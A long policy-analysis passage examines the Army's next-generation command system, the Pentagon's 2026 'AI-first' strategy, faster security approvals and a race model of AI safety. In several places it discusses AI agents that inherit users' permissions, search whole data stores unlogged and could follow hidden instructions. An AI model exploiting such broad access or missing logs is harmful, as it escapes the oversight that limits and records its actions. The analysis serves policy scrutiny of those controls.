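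Garciga told Reuters in early October that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, and that many issues had taken weeks or days to fix. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes an earlier statement in which he credited streamlined procedures that let his office help the program and the vendor rank the problems and "put mitigations in place." He also presented the episode as an example of building in security early.

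His account is plausible for the code, since developers can often patch a known flaw in days. It is harder to judge for access limits, because someone has to decide which of a division's many roles may see which data, and that takes more than a software update. The Army could also have reduced the risk without fixing the software, for example by limiting an exercise to people with clearance for everything on the network. Garciga did not distinguish between the three gaps in his published remarks, and neither he nor Anduril released test results.

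Army officials said the first exercise went ahead "without delay" on September 15, according to dev.ua, which would be ten days after the memo. Washington Technology reports that it took place in late September. On either date, at least one application still had known flaws, since developers were still working on it in October, though that application may not have been part of the exercise. Garciga also said the Army might approve continuous authority to operate for Palantir's cloud service, on which the system relies, as early as the following week.

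### The program grows

In December 2025 lawmakers were considering a defense bill that would withhold half the system's development funds until they had more proof that it worked, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The Army meanwhile ran a series of exercises with the 4th Infantry Division. After one in January and February 2026, Army testers reported progress in all four layers, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Months after Chiulli had described the system's weaknesses, the testers still had to review its vulnerabilities and profile how well it would survive new threats, work they left to future events.

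GAO also notes that the Army rated Anduril's prototype as low in technical risk because it continued earlier work on a larger scale. This does not contradict Chiulli, because technical risk is the chance that a product won't be developed as planned, and a product developed on time can still be easy to break into.

The May 2026 exercise was much larger, with more than 2,500 devices, 40 applications and simulated cyber and electromagnetic attacks, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). On June 22 the Army chose Anduril to lead the Army-wide common data layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Palantir and Raft, another software company, would supply parts of it. Lockheed Martin had built a competing version with the 25th Infantry Division. The Army gave no price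 because it placed the order under a ten-year agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*.

In late July, after a large trial in the Mojave Desert, Army leaders declared the system ready to scale. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the heat affected the hardware, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The Anduril contract, dated September 30, began with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands Army divisions across the Pacific. Two weeks later, the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for more applications, as *US Army taps 9 companies to build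 next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports. Unassessed applications had been one of Chiulli's three main complaints, so each new supplier adds to the reviewers' work.

The Army has not published a follow-up to the September memo. The closest substitute is Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), based on a press visit to the desert trial. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernizing command systems, said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. The Army had turned away vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements. Ellis argued that stopping to dismantle the whole system for scans would "take forever," so security teams scan software as they add it and keep scanning while soldiers use it. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behavior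 in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

These measures deal directly with the third gap. It is less clear how far they address the second, because a tool that monitors an application's behavior does not necessarily record which documents a particular captain opened. It is least clear whether they limit access. Soldiers had complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and commanders pushed the vendors to let them log in once, with further controls running in the background. A single login can be combined with strict limits on each role or with the open access that Chiulli found. Army Cyber Command, which defends the service's networks, assessed the system's defenses repeatedly during the year and passed its findings to the developers. Those findings could settle the matter, but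 the Army has not released them.

### How far one case goes

When Chiulli wrote, the prototype was a few weeks into its contract, and its builders had connected the data but not yet added the controls. Because nobody had removed a working control, this is weaker evidence of loosening than a canceled rule would be. But soldiers would soon use the system in live exercises, and Chiulli warned that users could misuse sensitive classified information.

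The accreditation process also worked. The official responsible for accepting the risk found the gaps before the division's first exercise and described them bluntly. If the Army's account is right, the developers then fixed most of them without moving the date. That would weaken the case for shortening security review, since the review was valuable and apparently caused no delay. It would also weaken the claim that software built in quick steps cannot be made safe. Automated checks would probably have caught only part of the problem, since a code scan does not necessarily show that a supply clerk can read the artillery plans.

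The case also cannot prove that speed caused the gaps. The public knows about this memo because reporters obtained it. Similar memos about slowly built systems may exist but remain unpublished, and without them we cannot tell whether fast projects have more such gaps than slow ones.

Chiulli's findings concerned human users, but the Army intends the pooled data to feed AI tools, and the findings matter more for an AI agent than for a soldier. An agent with inherited permissions on that platform could have searched the entire store, and no log would have shown what it read. Giving the agent its own identity would not have helped much, because the platform had no working way to give one account less access than another.

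### Haste and the argument about China

Chiulli named haste as a cause, writing in the memo that "there seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" without the oversight or process to do it safely. In the passages that Breaking Defense and Reuters published, Chiulli does not mention China, a presidential order or competition with another country. The Army does not name China either in its announcements of the award, the data baseline or the desert trial, where it refers to speed, the enemy and future wars in general terms.

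Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, came closest to making the competition argument. He told senators in May 2026 that the biggest risk to the Army's modernization was "not going fast enough," and that five years was too long to equip every division. In July he added that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest will win. Driscoll used this to support building and fielding a system quickly, but it is an argument for one that works quickly in battle. The two goals can conflict, because an adversary with undetected access to the network could read the same data that lets an American commander fire first.

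The program's history also weakens the case for a direct link to the 2025 orders. The Army began planning the software in September 2024, before Trump returned to office, and an earlier stopgap network grew out of lessons from the war in Ukraine. GAO does identify one connection, which is that in March 2025 Hegseth made flexible contracts like Anduril's the default for new software under the Department's software purchasing rules. The change encouraged such contracts but included no instruction to leave out access limits or logs. The документs' references to China are mainly indirect, through the decision to equip the Pacific corps next and a national strategy focused on near-peer adversaries. There is therefore documentary support for linking the missing controls to a hurried schedule, but it is an inference that rivalry with China led to that schedule.

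## January 2026: the AI strategy that put the burden of proof on refusing data

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum, on January 9, 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) ordered every component to become "AI-first" and called military AI a race in which "speed wins." The Department issued two related memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight. One of them reorganized Advana, the Department's shared data and analytics system, around a new War Data Platform. AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the intended result as "standardized, secure access to trusted data." Hegseth presented the strategy on January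 12 in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas.

Hegseth did not name China in the public text of the AI strategy. He wrote of "adversaries," "the enemy" and an "AI arms race," and put some projects in a classified annex. The strategy is therefore much better evidence that he made haste a policy than that he did so because of China in particular.

### Who has to justify a refusal

The data clause first gave each military department and component 30 days to provide the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Department's AI work, with an up-to-date catalog of its data at every classification level. The catalogs had to show what data each component holds, which system interfaces lead to it and how to get access to it. A May 2021 Department memorandum had already required such catalogs, and Hegseth added the deadline. He also told the under secretary for intelligence to give intelligence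 data "parallel treatment" within the same 30 days.

A catalog could help an agent work under tight limits without giving it access to any files. The port planner's agent could learn that a logistics folder holds harbor surveys and request only those, which would partly meet the 9/11 Commission's objection. But a list of the Department's data and the interfaces for accessing them would also be very useful to an intruder, and the memorandum has no rule on who may read the catalogs.

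Hegseth then authorized the CDAO to "direct release of any DoW data to cleared users with valid purpose." An office that denies a CDAO request must justify the denial to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, within seven days. Michael can "remediate" the matter himself or take it to the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg.

Suppose the CDAO requests a regional command's shared folders for a new planning agent, but the office that keeps the personnel inquiries wants to refuse. Under the practice Hegseth attacked, the office could refuse and wait for the CDAO to find someone senior enough to overrule it. Now the office has a week to send a written justification to the official in charge of removing barriers to AI. If it agrees to the request, it doesn't have to explain why. The CDAO would also probably ask for a whole database, because catalogs usually list data by database.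 The office might then have to defend withholding thousands of harmless files to protect a few hundred sensitive ones.

Hegseth was blunter in person, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He said that offices refusing access "better have a good justification" and called "data hoarding" a national security risk. Persistent cases would go to Feinberg, who could, within the limits of the law, reassign or fire staff or withhold money. The memorandum contains no matching penalty for releasing too much data. Other rules punish people who mishandle classified information, but officials have a good excuse if they release data on the CDAO's instructions, and they have to explain themselves to Michael if they refuse.

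Under the clause, users still need a clearance and release must be "consistent with security guidelines." In the speech, Hegseth promised only "all appropriate data." Executive Order 13526, which a defense secretary cannot repeal, still requires a need to know for classified information. "Valid purpose" sounds looser than need to know, though Hegseth may have meant the same thing. The bigger change may be in who determines a need to know. The executive order is vague on this, so the CDAO could plausibly do it instead of the office that knows the documents.

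Hegseth set a deadline for justifying a refusal but none for answering a request, so an office could still delay by not responding. The memorandum applies the seven-day rule only to requests from the CDAO, while in the speech he applied it to "data access requests" in general.

### Whether an agent is a "cleared user"

The memorandum does not define "user" or "valid purpose," and the data clause does not mention agents. Yet two of the seven "pace-setting projects" that Hegseth announced in the same document are meant to build agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution," and Enterprise Agents covers office work. A third project, GenAI.mil, was to offer commercial AI models to three million staff at all classification levels.

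An agent cannot hold a clearance, so the most literal reading is that the user is the person running it. The port planner receives the data for a valid purpose, and her agent inherits her access and purpose. That purpose covers about 200 documents, but the clause does not limit the agent to those. Each new release to her account would expand what the agent can search.

The purpose could also be the project's. Hegseth wanted to unlock data for "AI exploitation" and complained that "our developers and operators" could not use it. A team building a planning agent might say its purpose is to develop that agent, and almost any database would serve that purpose. Officials would then judge need to know once, for a program and a database, and nobody would judge it again when the planner began work on one port. This reading fits the memorandum's aims well, and it departs furthest from the older idea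 that someone who knows a document decides whether a colleague needs it.

A program could instead give the agent its own identity and treat the assigned task as its purpose. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids this. The "security guidelines" might settle the question if any of them covered agents, but Hegseth did not identify which guidelines he meant. The two main AI security sections of the defense authorization act, which became law three weeks earlier, do not settle whether an agent counts as a user or whose purpose it serves. Whoever configures the system therefore has to decide. The project leaders had six months to hold a first demonstration with real users, and inherited permissions are the much easier choice on that schedule.

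### Faster approvals, 30-day models and speed metrics

Hegseth listed ATOs, testing and certification, data sharing and contracting among the "blockers" the Department had to eliminate. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war." The CDAO was to work with the chief information officer on "cross-domain data access," meaning access to data across networks of different classification levels, and on "rapid ATO reciprocity on behalf of pace-pushing leaders." He thus tied reciprocity to how fast the person asking wanted to move instead of the risk of the system. Hegseth did not cancel the exception for serious risk or the dispute procedure in Hicks's 2024 memorandum, but he did not repeat them either.

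Approvals did not speed up nearly as much as he wanted. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a mid-2026 survey in which no Department decision-maker reported an authorization taking less than six months. "Reciprocity" often still meant redoing the whole review. In late October, Michael ordered a study of whether a common or reciprocal authorization was feasible for commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

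Hegseth told the CDAO to agree on a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release," and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The order requires the Department to be able to deploy models that quickly, not to deploy every new model, but staff under monthly review may overlook this distinction.

Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, compares the 30-day deadline with current practice in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026). He reports that all three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an ATO. An office that takes three to six months would have to cut that time by two thirds to five sixths to meet the deadline. An Army approval for an office network also does not carry over to equipment in the field, which needs another assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital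 and AI officer, said the process can take up to two years, GovCIO Media reported. None of these figures is solid, but they all far exceed 30 days.

Automation might close much of that gap for security checks, but performance testing is harder to speed up. Courtney explains that the Department's manual on testing AI requires government test data independent of the contractor's training data. Each service sets its own standard for sufficient evidence, and none has to accept another's results. A service that needs new test data, labeled in its own way, could easily spend the whole month preparing it before running any tests.

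This matters more for an agent than for a chat program. When engineers replace the model inside an agent, its permissions and server may stay the same, so the security file barely changes even though the agent's behavior can change a great deal. The new model may resist hidden instructions that fooled the old one, or it may run more searches and open folders the old one never opened. The Department cannot determine which from tests of the old model.

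Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to create measures of "deployment velocity" and cycle time for the pace-setting projects, and Michael and Feinberg would see these measures every month. The CDAO would rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact, and measure how much people used each system and how it affected the mission. Those usage and impact figures would largely determine future funding. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could have their budgets reviewed.

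The memorandum asks for "rapid and secure" development of office agents, but Hegseth ordered no count of data exposures, successful attacks or files that an agent opened unnecessarily. A measure of mission impact could include accuracy. An agent that can search everything will answer more questions than one with narrow access, so people will probably use it more. A program manager who restricted an agent's access could therefore see her usage figures fall, with no security figure to justify the change.

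### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which he called a "SWAT team" in the speech. It would meet monthly, with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles to higher officials. Non-statutory requirements come from Department policy rather than an act of Congress. They include much of accreditation, such as the details of the seven steps and the manual on testing AI.

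Congress had just narrowed the Board's reach somewhat. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, required a Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, or by mid-June. The policy must address prompt injection, data leakage, model tampering and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The Secretary also had to review the Department's existing AI security and report the gaps to Congress by August 31, 2026.

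AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces a requirement for a contractor security framework covering insider threats, poisoned training data, unintended exposure of data, and continuous monitoring. The Department must write the framework's practices into its contract rules or take similar action. For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

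The table applies the Board's authority to some of the rules that affect AI agents. The last column follows from who made each rule.

| Rule | Who made it | Can the Board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Department's accreditation steps and its manual on testing AI | The Department | Yes, except where they repeat federal law |
| A government official's formal decision to authorize a system | Congress | No |
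| An operational test report before full production, for major programs on the oversight list | Congress | No |
| Need to know for classified information | The president | No; only a president can change it |
| A cybersecurity policy that addresses prompt injection and data leakage | Congress requires it; the Department writes it | Not the duty to have one, but perhaps individual rules in it |
| An assessment of major AI systems by January 2028 | Congress | No |
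| Senior officials' review of autonomous weapons | The Department | Uncertain; the deputy secretary can waive it under the directive itself |

The cybersecurity policy is the most important case for agents, but the protection is weaker than it appears because Congress specified what subjects the policy must cover without requiring least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, or a log that distinguishes the agent from its user. Any such rule in the policy would be the Department's own, and the Board could argue that it may waive the rule for one project as long as the policy as a whole remains in force. A lawyer could reply that Congress told the Secretary to "develop and implement" the policy, and that enough exceptions would amount to not implementing it.

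The assessment requirement applies only to "major" systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that these must have at least 500 users a year, and that systems used only for research or testing do not count. A powerful planning agent in a small headquarters cell could fall outside the definition. The assessment team has until June 2027 just to write its methods, and the 30-day deadline would allow the Department to change models many times before then.

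Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that the Department had missed the deadlines to set up three bodies that the act authorized, including that assessment team and a task force on sandboxes, which are isolated environments for trying out AI. Basumallik and colleagues were more cautious about a steering committee on advanced AI that was due in April. They found no public sign of it by the end of June, but noted that the Department does not have to announce it. Even if the Board leaves these statutory duties untouched, the safeguards can still be missing if the Department sets up the responsible bodies late.

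Congress also wanted speed. The act's section on contractors requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI. The act also requires an "expedited review process" for products that need an ATO, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Based on the January memorandum, Basumallik and colleagues expect the Department to favor speed over security, and they urge Congress to check the result.

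No specific waiver by the Board appears to have become public. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Department with clearing barriers that were "long overdue for removal," but do not name one. If the Department waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must send Congress a written explanation within 30 days, including how long the waiver will last. Hegseth set no comparable requirement for the Board's other waivers, whereas Biden's 2024 framework required a published annual count of waivers. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell whether the Board has been removing duplicate forms or security tests.

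### The case against the memorandum, and the defense

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at The George Washington University, argues that Hegseth treated oversight and speed as a zero-sum choice. In her view, by calling ATOs, testing and contracting procedures blockers, he turned them from a baseline that every program must meet into an exception that officials negotiate. *Professor* (Kirkland, 2026) quotes her observation that the memorandum expects new models within 30 days from "a department that spent years building lifecycle testing and assurance frameworks." Tillipman also noted that Hegseth gave the Board power to waive requirements but mentioned no compensating controls, which are safeguards that substitute for a missing one.

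Tillipman sees the same reversal in contracts. Hegseth ordered standard terms allowing the Department "any lawful use" of the AI services it buys. As a result, she told Kirkland, "oversight becomes something the government must justify adding." She expects this to affect the Department's rights to audit a supplier, obtain data and demand tests. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the wider American practice of regulating AI through contracts flexible but "profoundly inadequate."

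Her argument depends heavily on staffing. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs have shrunk the acquisition workforce, so fewer people are left to judge which requirements a program can safely skip. She expects the risk to grow as experienced staff continue to leave. Other evidence supports her. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, cites a GAO audit which found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry add that the office had begun to build clearer testing procedures before it lost people to the buyouts and a return-to-office order. The operational test office, which Hegseth had cut in 2025, dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list.

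Hegseth ordered the Department to use special pay and hiring powers to fill technical AI roles, but the memorandum contains no equivalent plan for testers, authorizing officials or contracting officers.

Tillipman's description of oversight as newly negotiable goes slightly too far. Programs also negotiated under the old system, by shopping for an authorizing official who asked for little, and Biden's framework allowed waivers. The Board could also attach conditions to a waiver without being ordered to. But under Biden's framework, waiver requests went to a chief AI officer, who had to justify a waiver in writing. They now go to the Board, which exists to remove barriers. Hegseth said Michael, who set up the Board, would tell him every day whether the country was "gaining or losing" the technology competition.

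Other critics disagree about how much of the old system to keep. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung say the rush to apply AI is driving a campaign to "eviscerate" oversight. They give AI a larger role than Hegseth did in his stated reasons for cutting the test office. Courtney accepts the demand for speed but calls the Board reactive, because it deals with each obstacle after it appears. He would prefer a standing procedure that lets one service accept another's model by default. Kane and Chaudhry think the Board did necessary work but "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem." They would speed up accreditation through provisional approvals but keep an independent test of whether a system works, which no deadline could shorten.

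Hegseth wrote that the Department could not keep working with models "months or years old," and that newer ones were becoming "smarter and more robust every day." If newer models resist attacks better, there is a security argument for speed, because a long review keeps a weaker model in service. He also argued that two decades of military and intelligence operations had given the United States data no other military can match, but that this advantage is "meaningless" if developers and operators cannot use it. In the speech, he blamed layers of committees that "coordinated but never decided." GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael making the same argument: "Speed defines victory in the AI era." In the memorandum, Hegseth asserted that delay is the greater risk without supporting the claim.

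Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave the most detailed outside defense. Sankar (2026) writes in *The Last Supper Is Over* that the Department took 18 months after ChatGPT's release to approve OpenAI's models even for unclassified work. He accuses older programs of hoarding data to protect their territory, in violation of sharing rules that were already years old, and welcomes a board that can "say 'No' to the bureaucracy." His company sells software that joins up military data, so he has an obvious interest in the outcome, but his complaint about data is serious. If an office can refuse without giving reasons, nobody can tell whether it is protecting a source or a budget. The seven-day rule exposes both kinds of refusal, and a well-founded one may survive.

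This defense works best when the person requesting data has a definite task that both sides can examine. It is weaker when the requester is an agent, because an office cannot weigh the harm of a release without knowing which queries the agent will later run and which other files it will combine with the results. Sankar and Hegseth both assume that the danger is withholding too much, and neither explains how an office should justify refusing a request when the eventual use of the data is open-ended.

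Carroll's study for CSET, the Georgetown research center, proposes keeping much of the speed by making reciprocity automatic for defined classes of systems that meet standard critical controls. An ATO from one official would then allow use across the services. An explicit "no list" would exclude particular high-risk platforms and missions. Hegseth's public memorandum has no such list. The Board has the same power to waive requirements for all the pace-setting projects, which range from office paperwork to choosing and striking targets.

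## Does delay cost more than error?

In the January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the Department of War to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He is probably right about most approval delays, since programs spend much of that time finding the right official, filling in forms and waiting, but he is probably wrong about the few controls that limit what an AI agent can reach and record what it did. Those controls seem to take far less time, and they prevent damage that faster adoption cannot repair.

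The memorandum does not define "alignment." AI researchers use the word for whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth may have meant something looser, such as agreement among offices, since the word appears in a paragraph about learning speed and cycle times. If he meant what researchers mean, accepting imperfect alignment makes it more important to keep access limits, because they contain the damage when an agent does something its user did not want.

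As an argument about competition with China, the claim has four premises:

- Security approval causes the delay.
- Delay reduces the US military's advantage.
- China does not wait.
- A security failure costs less than the time saved by risking one.

### How long approval takes

Carroll found that nobody has good data on how long delays last, and people measure them from different starting points. A program manager counts from the contract award, an authorizing official from the arrival of a complete file, and a contractor from the day the requirements become clear. All three can give honest figures for the same project that differ by many months.

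The most useful estimates come from interviews. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) gives an expected range of 6 to 18 months for the process, with some cases reaching 24, based on interviews that graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School held with 17 Navy and Air Force personnel in the fall of 2024. *Policy says move faster* (Second Front Systems, 2026) reports a higher range of 12 to 18 months or longer from a survey of 200 Department decision makers, probably the same survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite. The higher range is somewhat suspect because it comes from a paid article by a company that sells a faster route through the process.

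Civilian agencies seem to be quicker. An Agriculture Department official put the federal average at 210 days and said his department had cut some approvals to two months, according to MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*. A year is therefore a fair rough estimate for a first military approval, though not a measured average.

Some approvals are much faster. Under the Air Force's Fast Track, developers, security experts and assessors work together in short bursts, do less paperwork and test the system under realistic conditions. Porchia and Finkenstadt, relying on a 2018 source, report times as short as five weeks. Carroll warns that nearly every claim of a dramatic speedup comes from a program that already had automated tools and a relationship with its approving official. An application designed for an approved software platform can inherit more than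 80% of its controls from that platform, which leaves far less to assess. But such platforms are scarce. The Defense Innovation Board's *Lowering Barriers to Innovation* (2024) called the shortage of approved cloud environments a bottleneck in itself. By April 2026 the Army had only four platforms with continuous authority to operate, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026).

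The best cost figures also come from civilian agencies. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) examined authorizations under FedRAMP, the government's shared approval program for unclassified cloud services. Most agencies estimated spending between $69,000 and $400,000 to sponsor one service. Companies estimated between $300,000 and $3.7 million, but they did not all count the same expenses. One company's figure of about $367,000 covered only its outside assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million included labor and infrastructure changes. GAO could not determine actual costs because agencies and companies had not fully tracked them.

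### Waiting, paperwork and controls

The premise that approval causes delay groups together several kinds of delay, only some of which protect anything. The last column of the table is a judgment based on what each activity does.

| Where the time goes | Evidence | Would cutting it weaken a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an official and getting access to the right portals | More than half of 20 projects in one security firm's survey had access delays, as Carroll reports | No |
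| Working out what the official wants | All the projects in that survey that took over a year cited unclear expectations | No |
| Completing the file | 17 tasks in sequence take from weeks to over six months, according to Porchia and Finkenstadt | Partly, since the file contains the evidence that controls work |
| Waiting for a decision | At least one program met a backlog of more than a year, Carroll reports | No |
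| Repeating the review for a second organization | 44% in Second Front Systems' survey called automatic reciprocity largely "aspirational" | Partly, since an agent's data connections differ between sites |
| Changing the product to meet security requirements | Eight of 13 cloud companies told GAO that this was slow and costly | Yes |

The firm's 20 projects took up to 36 months. Its clients are not a random sample, but their complaints match the other studies' findings. Porchia and Finkenstadt add that most people learned of their mistakes only at final approval, and they blame a lack of training and procedures that vary between offices. Carroll found that an authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. An official short of time tends to judge a file by whether it looks familiar, so a secure system with unusual paperwork can wait longer than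 a less secure one with the expected forms.

None of these studies timed the controls separately from the paperwork. The Fast Track figure suggests that a serious security review can be done in weeks, at least for suitable software. But GAO's interviews show that the controls themselves are sometimes slow, since some companies had to replace their encryption or rebuild services designed for commercial customers. Deciding who may see which data could also take longer than the software work, as with the Army's prototype.

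Victoria Pillitteri of NIST, which publishes the catalogue of controls, blames delays on how agencies use it. According to MeriTalk, she said that an agency that finds the ATO a bottleneck has "a cultural problem" because it is working through every control instead of choosing the ones its mission needs. As a NIST official, she has a reason to defend the catalogue. But her diagnosis is close to Carroll's, and both suggest that the Department could save a lot of time without giving up important controls.

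Security approval also does not seem to slow everything equally. In MITRE's *State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026), 79% of 1,235 respondents rated the Department's ability to field equipment rapidly as moderately or extremely effective. About half of the respondents worked in private industry, and they were rating acquisition as a whole, not accreditation. Still, such a high rating would be unlikely if security approval held up everything.

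Congress has tried to shorten the wait for approvals. Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires Department-wide time limits, a way to appeal delays, and written reasons when an approval stalls. The Department must also send Congress regular reports on its decisions and denials. If those reports include dates, they could supply the figures on delay that nobody has now. Carroll considers Section 1521 the first reform to hold authorizing officials accountable for lateness as well as for breaches. Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, said that the shift to continuous monitoring was under way, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

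### A worked example with fictional numbers

All the numbers in this example are fictional. Suppose a planning agent gives a regional command 10 units of military value a month. Full approval takes 12 months, including three weeks to set up access limits and activity logging. These two controls reduce the chance of a breach that would destroy 300 units of value from 20% to 5%. For simplicity, assume the rest of the approval process adds no protection.

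The expected loss from a breach is its probability multiplied by the damage it would cause. That is 60 units without the controls and 15 with them, so the controls reduce the expected loss by 45.

| Choice | Value lost by waiting | Expected loss from a breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the agent at once, without the controls | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Spend three weeks on the controls, then use it | About 7 | 15 | About 22 |
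| Wait for the full 12 months | 120 | 15 | 135 |

Waiting the full year loses 120 units to save 45, so critics of the approval process would be right to call that delay wasteful. But the three-week delay loses only about 7 units to save the same 45. Someone who compares only the first and last rows will conclude that security loses more than it saves, and will miss the three-week option, which has the smallest overall loss.

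The result depends on how much harm a breach would do. The controls cut the probability of a breach by 15 percentage points, so on average they prevent 15% of that harm. If a breach would do only 40 units of harm, the controls prevent 6 units and cause 7, and the command should skip them. They break even when a breach would do about 46 units of harm. A breach of an agent that searches public regulations might well do less than that, while a breach of one that can read a command's war plans would almost certainly do more. Waiting the full year is better than using the agent without controls only if a breach would do more than 800 units of harm.

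The other assumptions, about how long the controls take and how well they work, could be off by a good deal without changing the result. With a 300-unit breach, the controls remain worthwhile if they take up to four and a half months. They would also be worthwhile if they cut the chance of a breach by only three percentage points.

A permanent loss of usefulness is a greater threat to the result. As the 9/11 Commission's argument implies, an agent with narrow access may miss a file that its user needed. Suppose the agent would produce 360 units of value over the three years the command uses it. If access limits reduce that by 5%, the command loses another 18 units, and the limits are still worthwhile. If they reduce it by more than about 10%, the command would do better without the two controls. It would then make sense to widen the agent's access but keep the logs, which don't prevent the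 agent from finding anything.

### How much a month of delay matters

The argument that delay reduces military advantage predates the current enthusiasm for AI. In *Software is Never Done*, a 2019 draft for the Defense Innovation Board, McQuade, Murray and colleagues argued that threats to the United States were changing ever faster and that the Department's ability to respond depended on its ability to develop and deploy software. Carroll cites Ukraine, which kept fighting through Russian cyberattacks partly by integrating commercial technology quickly, with help from companies such as Microsoft, SpaceX and Palantir. The same war also shows the harm that weak security causes. Carroll cites an estimate that Russia's combined cyber and physical attacks on Ukraine's power grid caused five weeks of blackout in total.

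A month's delay is harder to value in peacetime, when much of the benefit of a new tool is what soldiers learn by using it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them first. He was writing about economic power, but a similar argument might apply to armies. It would support Hegseth's wish to give three million staff access to AI, but would give much less support to a rule requiring the newest model to be available within 30 days, because a force that uses last year's model well may be ahead of one that has just installed the latest.

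The age of the model does matter for some work. Cameron Stanley, the Department's AI chief, warned that a model that takes two years to approve is outdated before it reaches users, GovCIO Media reports. But a model that is outdated for writing code can still be good enough to summarize supply reports. The advantage of getting a model to users a month sooner therefore varies between tasks, but the memorandum treats them alike.

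### What race models predict

The best-known model of how competition erodes safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

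A team's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, it is 1 if the team wins and 1 − e if a rival wins, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same level:

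s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams (n = 2), μ = 1 and enmity (e) = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same μ and e, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is 0.5, both choose complete safety. Safety also improves when μ is larger, because skill then decides the race more than corner-cutting does.

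If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This is the most precaution it can take without giving the second team a reason to cut corners and overtake it. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called it surprising that more information could make a race more dangerous.

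The model supports conflicting conclusions about the January memorandum. Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries. In the model, a leader can use its lead to improve safety, so a country that is ahead should be more careful than one that is level with its rival. But Hegseth also described the competition as a race that America must win, and a government that regards a rival's success as a catastrophe has a high e, which pushes it toward taking risks even when it is ahead.

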